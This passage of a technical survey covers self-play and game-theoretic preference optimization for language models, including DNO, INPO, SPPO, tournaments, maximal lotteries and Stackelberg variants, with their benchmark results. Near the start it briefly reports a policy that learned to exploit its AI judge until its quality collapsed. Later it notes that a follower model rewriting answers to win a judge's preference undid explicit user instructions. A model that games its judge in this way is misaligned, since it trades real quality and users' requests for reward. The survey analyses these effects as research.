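How a developer distributes a limited number of comparisons also matters. In Yu's control tasks, which unfold over many time steps, 10% of the comparisons were enough when the judge compared all pairs at a few time steps. Comparing one random pair at every time step did not work as well.

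Another option is to compare every response with a single anchor, which takes only about K calls. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a language model this way with GRPO. The model's developers presented the anchor and the response in the same order for all responses to a prompt, so that position bias cancelled within each group. They used the judge's verdicts because scores for individual responses had covered only about a quarter of the available range, and the judge's raw preference logits gave nearly the maximum reward for marginal differences.

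Human raters preferred the resulting model to another model, GLM 5.2, 56.3% of the time, close to the 56.5% the developers had predicted from their internal ratings. The developers still had to subtract a penalty for length, and in an earlier version of the training, the policy learned to exploit the judge and its quality collapsed.

Comparing every response to a fixed anchor produces a reward that depends only on the prompt and the response, so it cannot represent cyclic preferences. *Writing-Zero* avoids this limitation by comparing each response to a fresh sample from the policy, but this adds noise to the reward.

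In a tournament, opponents are chosen based on the results so far. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) compares each new response with the current best, worst and median responses in its group. This takes fewer than 192 calls for 64 responses, about the same as giving each response six random opponents, and the developer learns more about where each response ranks. But the opponents are no longer a random sample from the policy, so the raw win rates are biased. The method corrects for this by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the results, but that model gives each response a single score, so it cannot represent cyclic preferences.

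*Tournament-GRPO* (2026) eliminates weaker responses round by round when training models to write long texts. It used 21 judge calls per prompt, the number three knockout tournaments of seven matches would take, while comparing all pairs of eight responses takes 28. Training took 68 hours instead of 89, and the final model scored 6 points higher than one trained on all pairs. Scoring responses individually did worse than either method.

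However, knockouts add luck from the draw and rank early losers only roughly. In the two-thirds cycle, a response that goes straight to the final wins the tournament 5/9 of the time, and the other two win 2/9 each, although all three have the same win rate against a uniform policy. Repeating the tournament with new draws averages out the luck, but the reward still measures success against opponents that have survived earlier rounds, which generally differs from r(y; π).

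Some developers avoid pairwise calls altogether. *IRPM* uses comparisons between groups to train a judge that then scores responses one at a time. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy against several earlier versions of itself, and its experiments use preferences from ordinary reward models. Scoring K responses then takes only K calls to each reward model, but preferences derived from a single reward model contain no cycles for the game to resolve.

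When people rather than AI models judge the pairs, each label costs far more than an extra response. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) therefore proposes generating many responses and asking people to label only the most informative pairs. The paper proves upper and lower bounds on the gap between a DPO-trained policy and the best policy, depending on which pairs are chosen. In tests on film reviews and dialogue, its selection method made better use of a fixed number of labels than common alternatives did.

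The theory assumes the Bradley-Terry model, under which comparing a with b and b with c is enough to infer how a compares with c. With arbitrary preferences, someone would have to label the third pair too, because the first two comparisons would give no information about it.

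## Methods that avoid computing the reward and their results

The reward r(y; π) takes a lot of computation to estimate because it is an average over many opponents. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses without computing a reward. In 2024, three teams adapted this approach to the self-play update, producing Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO) and Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO). All three methods raised benchmark scores substantially, but it is much harder to establish whether the policy-dependent reward was the reason.

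### Turning the update into a regression

The self-play update multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r(y; π_t)/η) and rescales. To turn this into a supervised learning problem, Rosset and colleagues define an implicit reward for any candidate policy π:

ρ_π(y) = η log(π(y)/π_t(y)) + η log Z_t

This is DPO's implicit reward with the current policy π_t in place of the reference policy. Taking logarithms of the update shows that if π is the exact next policy, ρ_π(y) equals r(y; π_t) for every response. As in DPO, the intractable term with Z_t cancels in the gap between two responses:

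g_π(y, y') = η log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η log(π(y')/π_t(y'))

DNO trains this gap to match the gap in win rates, g*(y, y') = r(y; π_t) − r(y'; π_t). The loss for each pair is

−σ(g*) log σ(g_π) − (1 − σ(g*)) log(1 − σ(g_π))

This is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting a probability, with σ(g*) as the target and σ(g_π) as the prediction. Its derivative with respect to g_π is σ(g_π) − σ(g*), so the loss is smallest when the two gaps are equal. The exact next policy makes them equal for every pair at once. It is also the only policy that does, because equal gaps fix log(π/π_t) up to a constant, and the constant follows from the probabilities adding up to one. ∎

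The logistic function only squeezes the gaps into the range from 0 to 1. It does not assume that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model.

In the cycle with two-thirds majorities, suppose the model gives brief, medium and long answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The long answer's reward then exceeds the medium answer's by 0.083, so the target is σ(0.083) ≈ 0.52. With η = 0.1, the loss is smallest when training multiplies the odds of long over medium by exp(0.083/0.1) ≈ 2.3, the same factor as in the self-play update.

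The pairs can come from any source, because the right policy minimizes the loss on every pair. PPO has to keep sampling from the policy while both the policy and the reward change. With DNO, a developer can generate one large batch of responses from π_t, add answers from a stronger model, and train on that fixed batch. The source still affects accuracy. Rosset and colleagues prove that the squared distance between the learned policy and the exact next one scales with a coefficient divided by the number of pairs. The coefficient is large when the pairs cover the new policy's responses poorly. Sampling from π_t is sensible because one step should not move the policy far.

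### The practical version of DNO

The targets σ(g*) still require win rates, and the practical version of DNO avoids them. One round has four steps:

1. Sample five responses to each prompt from the current model, and add one from a stronger model, the teacher. Rosset and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo.
2. Ask the teacher to rate all six responses side by side on a six-point scale, for qualities such as correctness and conciseness.
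3. Form pairs in which the better response scores at least 5 and the other at least two points less. One point is enough if the better response came from the model in training.
4. Train on these pairs with the DPO loss, using the current model as the reference, and start the next round from the result.

Each round also reuses up to 30% of the previous round's pairs and 15% of those from the round before that, to keep the model from returning to old mistakes.

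The fourth step drops the target σ(g*) by using the DPO loss, which treats it as 1. But win rates lie between 0 and 1, so g* is at most 1 and σ(g*) is at most σ(1) ≈ 0.73. Rosset and colleagues therefore multiply both the rewards and η by a constant c, which leaves the exact next policy unchanged but raises the target to σ(c · g*). The coefficient in the DPO loss is then cη. A large cη worsens their accuracy bound, so they keep only pairs with a large gap, which need a smaller c.

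The numbers do not fit this argument well. For a pair whose win rates differ by 0.5, a target of 0.99 requires c ≈ 9.2. The DPO coefficient was 0.1 or 0.05, and a coefficient of 0.1 gives η ≈ 0.011. The exact update would then multiply the odds of the better response by about 10²⁰. Training stops after one pass over the new pairs, long before the odds change that much, so the size of a step depends more on the learning rate and the amount of data than on η.

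Ratings also differ from win rates. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, point out that a large gap on a rating scale need not be a large gap in win rate. If the teacher rated each response without regard to the others, the ratings would be a response-level reward, and the method would be ordinary DPO repeated on fresh samples. But the teacher sees all six responses together, so its ratings can depend on the other responses, as a win rate does. There is some sign that they do. In Rosset and colleagues' experiment, the teacher's own answers were written in advance, yet their average rating fell from 4.99 to 4.59 over three rounds as the model's answers improved. Tsai and colleagues saw the same decline in their experiment, but each round used different prompts, so later prompts may have been harder.

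The opponents also differ from those in the theory. Each sample is compared with five responses, one of which comes from the teacher rather than the current policy, and the reused pairs keep ratings made against older policies. The convergence guarantee applies to the average of many policies, but developers run three to six rounds and keep a single model.

### INPO: leaving the averaging to the regression

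Zhang and colleagues, in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, found a loss that needs no win rates even in theory. INPO approximates ordinary mirror descent on the game with a KL penalty, in which each step multiplies m_t, the mixture of the current and reference policies, by exp(r(y; π_t)/η). Write u(y) = log(π(y)/m_t(y)). The developer draws two responses from π_t, asks for one verdict, and minimizes the average of

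(u(y⁺) − u(y⁻) − 1/(2η))²

where y⁺ is the winner and y⁻ the loser. The target, 1/(2η), is the same for every pair, so it is surprising that this works. To see why, take two responses y and y', of which y wins with probability P(y ≻ y'). Averaging over the verdict gives, apart from a constant,

(u(y) − u(y') − (P(y ≻ y') − 1/2)/η)²

The regression therefore fits differences of u to the preference probabilities. If the preferences are cyclic, no u fits every pair, but the best fit still has a simple form. Setting the derivative for each response to zero yields

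u(y) − (average of u) = (r(y; π_t) − 1/2)/η

with the average taken over π_t. This is the desired update. ∎

A Bradley-Terry fit reproduces overall win rates in much the same way, even where it mispredicts individual pairs. INPO draws its pairs from the current policy, so the win rates it recovers are the policy-dependent rewards. Single verdicts are very noisy, though. In the cycle with η = 0.1, every verdict pulls the gap towards either 5 or −5, while the correct gap between long and medium answers is 0.83.

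The proof requires random pairs from π_t, with the winner of each pair sampled according to the preference probability. Zhang and colleagues' experiments met neither requirement. They sampled eight responses per prompt, ran a knockout tournament to find the best and the worst, and trained on that pair only if the best beat the worst directly. This takes 11 comparisons instead of the 28 needed for all pairs, but the loss then pushes every selected pair towards the same gap, however close the two responses are.

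Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, criticize the squared loss for this reason. Their method, for image generators, keeps INPO's mixture of current and reference policies but uses a logistic loss like DPO's, which requires only that the better image come out ahead. The squared loss did substantially worse in their test. For example, on a measure of how well images match their prompts, its win rate against the original generator was 54.8%, versus 60.3% for the logistic loss. There is no comparable proof that the mirror descent update minimizes the logistic loss.

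### SPPO: a target for each response

DNO and INPO constrain only the gap between two responses. Training can widen a gap by making both responses less likely, as long as the loser's probability falls more. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, therefore give each response a target of its own. (Their method, SPPO, is separate from Swamy and colleagues' SPO.) In the notation used here, SPPO minimizes the average of

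(log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − (r̂(y; π_t) − 1/2)/η)²

where r̂ is the estimated win rate. A response that wins more than half of its comparisons should become more likely, and one that loses more than half should become less likely.

SPPO replaces log Z_t in the exact target, r(y; π_t)/η − log Z_t, with 1/(2η). By the same bounds as in the convergence proofs, log Z_t is never below 1/(2η) and exceeds it by at most 1/(8η²). In the cycle with η = 0.1, the excess is 0.05, so SPPO's targets would make the three probabilities add up to about 105%, although the relative probabilities are still right. With a much smaller η, the error could be far larger.

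SPPO needs win-rate estimates, which Wu, Sun and colleagues obtain by comparing all the sampled responses to a prompt with one another. This takes on the order of K² comparisons for K responses. They used PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters, so each comparison took little compute. Three rounds of training raised Mistral 7B Instruct's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 17.1% to 28.5%, and Llama 3 8B Instruct's from 22.9% to 38.8%. The training used no text or ratings from GPT-4.

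Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *S-SPPO* that PairRM, a small judge, often gives a response a very high or very low chance of winning against another that says almost the same thing. SPPO then trains the model to treat a trivial difference as a large one. Their method moves PairRM's estimated win rate towards 1/2 in proportion to the similarity of the two responses, and adds a term that keeps the network's internal representations of the responses apart. The Llama model's length-controlled win rate rose to 41.0%.

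They describe SPPO's training as prone to collapse, but the declines they report are modest. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that an AI judge grades out of 10, the Llama model's score fell from 8.01 after the first round to 7.93 after the third. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, its win rate fell from 31.0% to 29.8%.

### What DNO achieved

Rosset and colleagues report that DNO raised the win rate of Orca-2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 7% to 33%. These figures are not quite comparable, because only the second is adjusted for length. With both adjusted, the win rate rose from 10.8% to 33.1%, a gain of 22 points rather than 26. The run used about 600,000 prompts, each with a GPT-4 Turbo answer, over six rounds. The model's MT-Bench score rose only from 6.88 to 6.97.

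A smaller experiment with about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback allows a fairer comparison, because every method started from the same model.

| Training | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 10.8% | 1,174 |
| Imitating good answers from GPT-4 Turbo | 8.0% | 11.6% | 1,420 |
| DPO on existing pairs | 18.2% | 19.5% | 1,884 |
| DNO, three rounds | 25.0% | 22.6% | 2,228 |

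DNO's lead over ordinary DPO is 6.8 points before the length adjustment and 3.1 afterward. Rosset and colleagues note a sharp jump in response length after the first round, which they regard as computation wasted on a spurious signal. Over the three rounds, average accuracy on six reasoning and knowledge benchmarks rose from 65.2% to 67.5%, but accuracy on grade-school math problems fell from 63.5% to 54.2%.

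Tsai and colleagues at Synopsys, a chip-design software company, published an independent re-implementation in 2026. They ran the experiments in the second half of 2024, with GPT-4o as the teacher. After three rounds, both of their models did much better against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate before training | 31.7% | 6.8% |
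| After DPO on existing pairs | 37.0% | 7.1% |
| After three rounds of DNO | 45.3% | 18.4% |
| Average length before training, in characters | 2,237 | 1,375 |
| Average length after DNO, in characters | 3,786 | 7,506 |

The trained Llama model also scored higher than Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which reached 41.4%. This is less impressive than it sounds because, as Tsai and colleagues point out, another team had already trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to outscore the 70-billion-parameter version on this benchmark. That team used SimPO, a relative of DPO that gives each response a single score.

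One run on UltraFeedback's 63,967 prompts took about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o and 35 to 45 hours, with generation and training on four A100 GPUs. Half of the calls produced the teacher's answers, and the other half each rated six responses at once. Comparing every pair of the six in a separate call would have taken about 960,000 calls for the ratings alone. When Llama 3.1 70B or Mistral Large replaced GPT-4o as the rater, the models kept 62% and 82% of their gains, respectively.

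GPT-4o wrote the teacher's answers, rated the training responses, supplied the opponent on the benchmark and judged the result. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Li and colleagues that measured how much judges favor models trained on data from the judge itself or a related model. The average score for this bias was about 24% when the judge had generated the data and 3% to 9% when another model in the same family had. Some of the gain may therefore reflect answers that resemble GPT-4o's rather than better ones. No people judged the answers, and the team trained each configuration only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

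### Which parts of DNO mattered

The re-implementation also tested variants of the Llama run, in a separate configuration whose full version reached 43.9%.

| Variant | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No teacher answers | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| Teacher's answer always counts as better | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
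| Only pairs that the teacher wins | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| No reuse of earlier pairs | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

(The last variant started from a different checkpoint. A matching run with reuse reached 44.9%, or 45.1% without the length adjustment.)

Every component matters when scores are adjusted for length. Without the adjustment, three of the four variants score within a point of the full method, a difference smaller than the uncertainty of a single evaluation. The full method also produced the longest answers, and nobody has validated the adjustment for answers that long. The adjustment normally lowers the scores of long answers, but here it raised the full method's score. The ranking of the variants may therefore reflect the adjustment as much as the training.

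Varying the number of samples per prompt from one to seven changed the length-controlled win rate by only about two points, with no trend, and a single sample gave 44.9%. With one sample, every pair consists of the model's response and the teacher's, so the data provide no estimate of the policy-dependent reward, which is the response's win rate against the current policy. The single-sample run still did as well as the others, with a tenth of the training pairs used at five samples.

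### Several opponents, and images

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* extends INPO by measuring the new policy against a weighted set of earlier policies instead of just the current one and the reference. In the loss, the new policy's log-ratio between the better and worse response has to exceed a weighted sum of the same log-ratios under the earlier policies. Using a mixture of opponents is meant to reduce the abrupt changes between rounds that occur with a single opponent.

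The team trained Gemma 2 9B for three rounds with GPT-5-mini as the judge. The method's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 57.3%, compared with 56.1% for INPO, 56.0% for SPPO, 54.4% for DPO and 50.2% before training. On Arena-Hard, the method scored 52.3% and INPO scored 48.0%. The paper also stresses that only its own models scored above zero on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, but their score of 3.33% is one problem out of 30.

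Cyclic preferences cannot explain these differences, because the labels came from a single reward model. In a second variant, three players each follow a different reward model, and the best player reached 59.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Pooling the three reward models could create a cycle, but each player follows only its own. The players' payoffs no longer sum to a constant, so the equilibrium guarantees no longer hold.

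Hu and colleagues applied the approach to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, which generate images by gradually removing noise. For each prompt, the current model produced eight images and five automatic scoring models ranked them. The images with the best and worst average ranks formed the training pair. The average rank is a policy-dependent reward. If P(y ≻ y') is the share of the five scorers that prefer image y to image y', and there are no ties, an image's average rank is 8 − 7w, where w is its win rate against the other seven. The scorers' combined preferences can form a cycle, so this is one of the few experiments here in which cyclic preferences could have occurred.

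Averaged over the five scorers, the trained SDXL beat the original on 77.0% to 77.7% of prompts, depending on the test set. Online DPO, in which the model also learns from images it generates during training, beat it on 72.0% to 75.2%. The same five scorers labeled the training data and judged the results, so the figures measure how well each method optimized for the scorers, not whether people would prefer the images.

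### What produced the gains

Human or AI judges may well have cyclic preferences, but the experiments above were poorly suited to benefit from them. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test intransitive preferences. The experiments with DNO, SPPO, INPO and the multiplayer method also used new prompts in each round. A policy-dependent reward can express a cycle only by changing its ranking as the policy changes. These experiments ranked the responses to any one prompt under a single policy, so some response-level reward could have produced the same ranking. A cycle could affect training only if the model applied what it learned from one round's prompts to similar prompts in the next.

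Other explanations have better support, and one is the teacher model. In the re-implementation, removing GPT-4o's answers lowered the length-controlled score by 7 points, and all the training pairs were chosen using the teacher's ratings. Simple imitation isn't enough, however, since training on GPT-4 Turbo's answers barely helped Orca-2.5. A strong teacher isn't necessary either, because SPPO gained 11 to 16 points with a tiny judge and no outside answers.

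Fresh samples are another possible cause of the improvement. Rosset and colleagues collected all the pairs from three rounds of DNO, shuffled them, and retrained the original model on them in one pass. The win rate fell from 25.0% to 18.3%, about the same as DPO on existing pairs. The retrained model saw responses from later and better policies but did not generate them itself during training. Its MT-Bench score rose from 7.48 to 7.70, so the two benchmarks rank the models differently. Besides fresh samples, the retraining also removed the reset of the reference policy after each round.

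That reset alone could explain a good deal. Suppose the reward is a fixed response-level reward s(y). Three self-play steps multiply each response's original probability by exp(3s(y)/η). Standard training with a KL penalty of strength τ multiplies it by exp(s(y)/τ), so the three steps are equivalent to one round of standard training with τ = η/3. A method that keeps updating its reference can therefore outperform one with a fixed reference simply because it can move further from the starting model.

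Hu and colleagues' experiments isolate this effect fairly well. Their loss becomes online DPO when it uses only the original model as the reference. Giving half of the weight to the previous policy, with no other change, raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's average win rate on one test set from 74.8% to 78.5%. Both versions used the same kind of labels, so the reward did not cause the improvement.

Differences in results between losses are also hard to attribute to the game formulation. Chen, Zhu and colleagues compared SPPO with repeated rounds of DPO and identity preference optimization (IPO), using the same prompts, sampling and preference model. After three rounds with Mistral 7B, the length-controlled win rates were 28.5% for SPPO, 22.3% for DPO and 20.1% for IPO. In theory, IPO with self-generated pairs leads to the equilibrium and DPO does not, yet IPO had the lowest win rate.

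*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* comes closest to a compute-matched test of the reward itself. Zhang and colleagues trained the same Llama 3 8B model with two losses and two sources of labels, always using three rounds and eight responses per prompt. The labels came from either a Bradley-Terry reward model or a preference model that takes both responses as input. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, then the win rate on Arena-Hard.

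| | Labels from the reward model | Labels from the preference model |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated DPO | 28.3%, 24.2% | 28.5%, 29.6% |
| INPO | 37.6%, 34.7% | 42.6%, 37.8% |

The AlpacaEval score rises by 14.3 points from DPO with the reward model (top left) to INPO with the preference model (bottom right). Replacing DPO with INPO adds 9.3 of those points while still using the reward model's labels, which cannot contain cycles. Switching to the preference model then adds another 5.0 points with INPO, but the same switch adds only 0.2 with DPO. On Arena-Hard, DPO gains more from the switch than INPO does.

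The preference model therefore seems to help by a few points. It requires slightly more computation, with 11 comparisons per prompt instead of eight scores, although each comparison requires reading two responses. But it may help only because it is more accurate. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier tests in which it beat the reward model on RewardBench, where cycles cannot occur.

To distinguish between these explanations, a developer could use one preference model as the judge throughout and fit a response-level reward to its judgments. One copy of the language model would train on that reward and another on win rates against its own responses. Both would use the same samples, the same resets of the reference policy and the same total movement away from the starting model. Prompts would have to recur from round to round. If cycles are the right explanation, the win-rate copy should do better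 mainly on prompts where repeated judgments show that the judge's preferences are cyclic. The two copies should do about equally well on other prompts.

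## Whether the equilibrium is the right target

A policy-dependent reward can represent any preference table, but developers still have to decide which policy a given table should lead to. Most of the methods described so far aim for the equilibrium policy. This is a defensible way to combine conflicting preferences, but other targets suit some purposes better.

### The case for the equilibrium

Voting theorists call the equilibrium without a KL penalty a maximal lottery, a random choice among candidates that does at least as well on average as any other random choice when the two are compared head to head. According to Halpern and colleagues, Germain Kreweras introduced the idea and Peter Fishburn developed it systematically. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves that the equilibrium and the maximal lottery are the same even when some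 judges are indifferent, provided those judges choose at random when forced to pick.

The equilibrium therefore has the properties that voting theorists have proved for maximal lotteries. As shown earlier, it selects a Condorcet winning response when one exists and otherwise mixes several. Adding exact copies of a response doesn't change the total probability of that answer, although Halpern and colleagues warn that adding near-copies can, however close they are. In 1950 Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one meets all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt, who showed that maximal lotteries are the only rule to meet the main conditions when the outcome can be random.

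Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the theory by training Gemma 2 2B to name a favorite color, using 2,048 synthetic comparisons. One population had the same rankings as the earlier five-judge example. Three of the five judges liked blue best, but reward training produced red almost every time. When the researchers removed green from the options, reward training switched to blue. Self-play produced blue in both cases. In a population with cyclic preferences, self-play produced each color about a third of the time, while reward training produced only green, which was no more popular than the others.

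This clearly demonstrates collapse, but only with one-word answers and three options. The stability also depended on blue being a Condorcet winner. In the cycle with two-thirds majorities, which has no Condorcet winner, removing the long answer would raise the brief answer's share from a third to 100%.

A separate argument concerns how much people value the responses. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Gölz and colleagues, which assumes that each judge values every response between 0 and 1 and prefers y to y' with probability σ(k · (value of y − value of y')). A larger k means more consistent choices. The result bounds the ratio of the highest achievable average value to the average value of the trained policy's responses. For large k, this ratio is at most about k/2 at the equilibrium, and no method that uses one comparison per judge has a better worst case. For reward training without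 a KL penalty, the worst case is at least about k. Even the best possible guarantee is weak, because at k = 20 it allows a policy that achieves only a tenth of the possible value.

### Narrow majorities and strong minorities

Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy puts all its probability on a Condorcet winner, whether that response wins its pairwise comparisons with 51% or 99% of the vote. Suppose 51% of people value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, while the other 49% value A at 0 and B at 1. The average value is 0.31 for A and 0.75 for B, but the equilibrium policy always chooses A.

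With only two responses, reward training without a KL penalty makes the same choice, because the preference table doesn't record how strongly people feel.

With three responses, reward training can treat the minority better. In the earlier example with majorities of 51%, 51% and 99%, it favors the compromise b over the polarizing Condorcet winner a.

A KL penalty makes the size of the majority matter again. With two responses, a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, the equilibrium policy produces A 52% of the time if 51% of judges prefer it, and 99% of the time if 99% do. However, the penalty pulls the policy toward what the reference policy produces, which may not be what the minority wants.

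### What changing the payoff can achieve

Another possible remedy is to change the game's payoffs. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces each probability P(y ≻ y') with Ψ(P(y ≻ y')) for some function Ψ, and determines which functions preserve the equilibrium's main properties. It assumes no ties and no KL penalty. The last property in the table, Smith consistency, means that the policy uses only responses from the Smith set, the voting-theory term for the top tier of the majority ranking.

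| Property | Exact condition on Ψ |
|---|---|
| A Condorcet winner always gets all the probability | Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t ≥ 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2 |
| The same, and the policy is mixed whenever there is no Condorcet winner | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) for all t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2 |
| Smith consistency | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for all t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2 |

The second and third rows also assume that Ψ is continuous at 1/2. Without continuity, other functions work too, such as one that assigns one fixed value to any majority win and a different one to any loss.

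To see why the third condition is sufficient, note that any policy then scores exactly Ψ(1/2) against itself. Either player can copy the other, so at equilibrium the first player must score Ψ(1/2) and no opponent can push that score lower. Suppose the first player's policy sometimes gives a response from a lower tier. Let the opponent use the same policy restricted to its top-tier responses, or any top-tier response if it has none. The first player's top-tier responses average Ψ(1/2) against this opponent and its other responses score less, so the total falls below Ψ(1/2), a contradiction. ∎

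The log-odds satisfy this condition. General Preference Optimization averages log-odds instead of win rates, so its target policy also stays within the top tier. But no function in the table helps a 49% minority against a Condorcet winner, because that winner gets all the probability under all three conditions.

The condition also matters for trained preference models, because their errors can act like a Ψ. Shi and colleagues point out that several models in use don't guarantee that the probabilities for the two orders of a pair sum to 1. Suppose a model underrates whichever response comes first, turning 2/3 into 0.6, 1/3 into 0.2, and 0.49 into 0.45. Add to the cycle a fourth response that gets 49% of the vote against each of the others. If the trained policy's response always comes first, an even mixture of the cycle scores (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.2)/3 ≈ 0.43 against itself. The fourth response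 scores at least 0.45 against anything, so the trained policy always gives the one response that loses to all the others. Averaging the model's estimates over both orders prevents this.

Shi and colleagues also consider a stricter goal, preference matching. Under the Bradley-Terry model, its target is the judges' implicit distribution described earlier, π*(y) ∝ exp(r(y)).

**Theorem (Shi and colleagues).** Suppose the payoff between two different responses y and y' is f(π\*(y)/π\*(y')) for a smooth function f, and every response's payoff against itself is a constant C. If f and C depend on neither π\* nor the number of responses, no choice of f and C makes π\* the game's only solution for every π\* that gives all responses positive probability.

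Under Bradley-Terry, P(y ≻ y') depends only on the ratio π\*(y)/π\*(y'), so the theorem rules out every smooth Ψ. The restriction on the number of responses, n, is essential, because a payoff that uses n can work. If the payoff is −π\*(y')/π\*(y) between different responses and n − 1 between identical ones, π\* scores −(n − 1)π\*(y') + (n − 1)π\*(y') = 0 against any response y', so the opponent cannot gain by favoring one response over another. For a language model, though, n is the number of possible texts, which is unknown and enormous.

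The theorem does not cover games with a KL penalty. The earlier comparison with standard training showed that these games can produce π\* when the payoffs are log-odds.

### Matching the shares of the population

In the two-thirds cycle, each answer is the favorite of a third of the judges, and the equilibrium gives each a third of the time, but this match is a coincidence. Suppose 45% of judges have the ranking brief, medium, long; 35% have medium, long, brief; and 20% have long, brief, medium. The majorities still form a cycle, with 65% preferring brief to medium, 80% medium to long, and 55% long to brief. Pásztor and colleagues show that in the equilibrium of such a population, each answer's probability is 1 minus twice the share of judges who rank it second. The equilibrium is therefore 60% brief, 10% medium and 30% long, so medium appears only 10% of the time even though it is the favorite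 of 35% of judges.

A response can lose probability when a larger majority prefers it to another response. In the earlier cycle with majorities of 90%, 60% and 60%, y₁ gets a sixth of the probability, but it would get a third if its 90% majority were 60%.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang et al., 2025) proposes a rule that follows the population more closely. For each response y, let u(y) be its lowest win probability against any other response. The people who like y best choose it in every comparison, so their share of the population cannot exceed u(y). The rule gives each response a probability proportional to u(y). In the population above, the values of u are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, so the policy matches the shares exactly. The brief answer beats this policy 54% of the time, which is a modest sacrifice for proportionality.

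A policy cannot always match each response's probability to the share of people who like it best, because different populations can produce the same preference table. If half the judges rank three responses a, b, c and half rank them c, b, a, every pair ties. Every pair also ties if half rank them b, a, c and half c, a, b, but then the favorites are b and c instead of a and c. Kim and colleagues therefore ask only that each response's probability be at least some positive fraction of the share of people who like it best. Even this requirement conflicts with always selecting a Condorcet winner. With two responses and a 51% majority, the Condorcet winner would get all the probability, leaving none for the response that the other 49% prefer.

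Kim and colleagues measured the trade-off using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Reward training and the equilibrium both won about 77% to 78% of comparisons with a random film, but never recommended some people's favorites. The proportional rule won only 60%, but gave every film at least 49% of its proportional share. It was also harder to manipulate. By misreporting its preferences, a group could raise its favorite film's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under reward training, 1.2 under the equilibrium and less than 0.1 under a slightly less proportional version of the rule.

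With a language model trained on general instructions, the differences were much smaller. When the groups differed in their preferred level of expertise, the proportional policy won 76.1% of comparisons with the original model, and DPO won 77.0%. The weakest group's share relative to its size rose only from 0.13 to 0.14. GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences and sorted the responses into groups, and Kim and colleagues think noise in the sorting hid part of the effect.

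Proportionality is also the wrong goal when some judges are mistaken. If 20% of judges believe a false claim, a model shouldn't repeat it in 20% of its answers.

### When random answers are unwanted

Pásztor and colleagues object that random answers are undesirable where users need consistency and reliability. For factual questions, the equilibrium randomizes only if there is no Condorcet winner. If most judges recognize the correct answer, that answer wins every comparison and the policy always gives it. But judges' errors can form cycles, as they did when AI judges compared city sizes. The equilibrium then mixes wrong answers with right ones.

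The danger is greater for harmful requests. If a model refuses two-thirds of the time and complies one-third of the time, a user who asks five times has an 87% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. The equilibrium's guarantee applies only to a single response, so it doesn't protect against repeated attempts. A developer can restrict the game to acceptable responses before training, but can't tell from the preference table which responses those are.

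Choosing one answer from a cycle restores consistency, but a majority will still prefer some other answer. Whether that matters depends on the subject. For example, a user may never notice that an answer of a different length would have been slightly more popular.

### Answering in sequence

Pásztor and colleagues turn the game into a Stackelberg game, in which a leader gives a response and a follower sees it and tries to give a better one. The leader does best by choosing the response whose worst defeat is narrowest, so without a KL penalty it never needs to randomize. This response has the largest u(y), and it is always the Condorcet winner if there is one. In the unequal population above, the leader always gives the brief answer and the follower replies with the long one.

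The follower is useful when a person can ask for another answer. In the symmetric cycle, someone who wants a particular length gets it within two independent draws from the equilibrium 56% of the time, and within three draws 70% of the time. With a leader and follower, these figures are 67% and 100%, because the follower moves around the cycle. But a model that avoided repeating its earlier answers would do equally well here. The follower's ability to pick an answer that beats the previous one should matter more when there are many possible answers.

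In an experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the leader tied with a model trained by Nash-MD. The follower, which needs a second generation, beat that model 59% of the time. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the follower's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 44.6%, against 35.0% for the leader. But the follower satisfied only 61.9% of prompts on a test of precise instructions, against 71.7% for the leader, so rewriting an answer so that a judge prefers it can evidently undo something the user explicitly asked for.

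### Following a chain of improvements

Koriyama and Liang consider the equilibrium too pessimistic, because it prepares for the worst possible opponent. They propose a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current state. From a response y, the chain moves to y' with a probability proportional to

π_ref(y') · exp((P(y' ≻ y) − 1/2)/τ)

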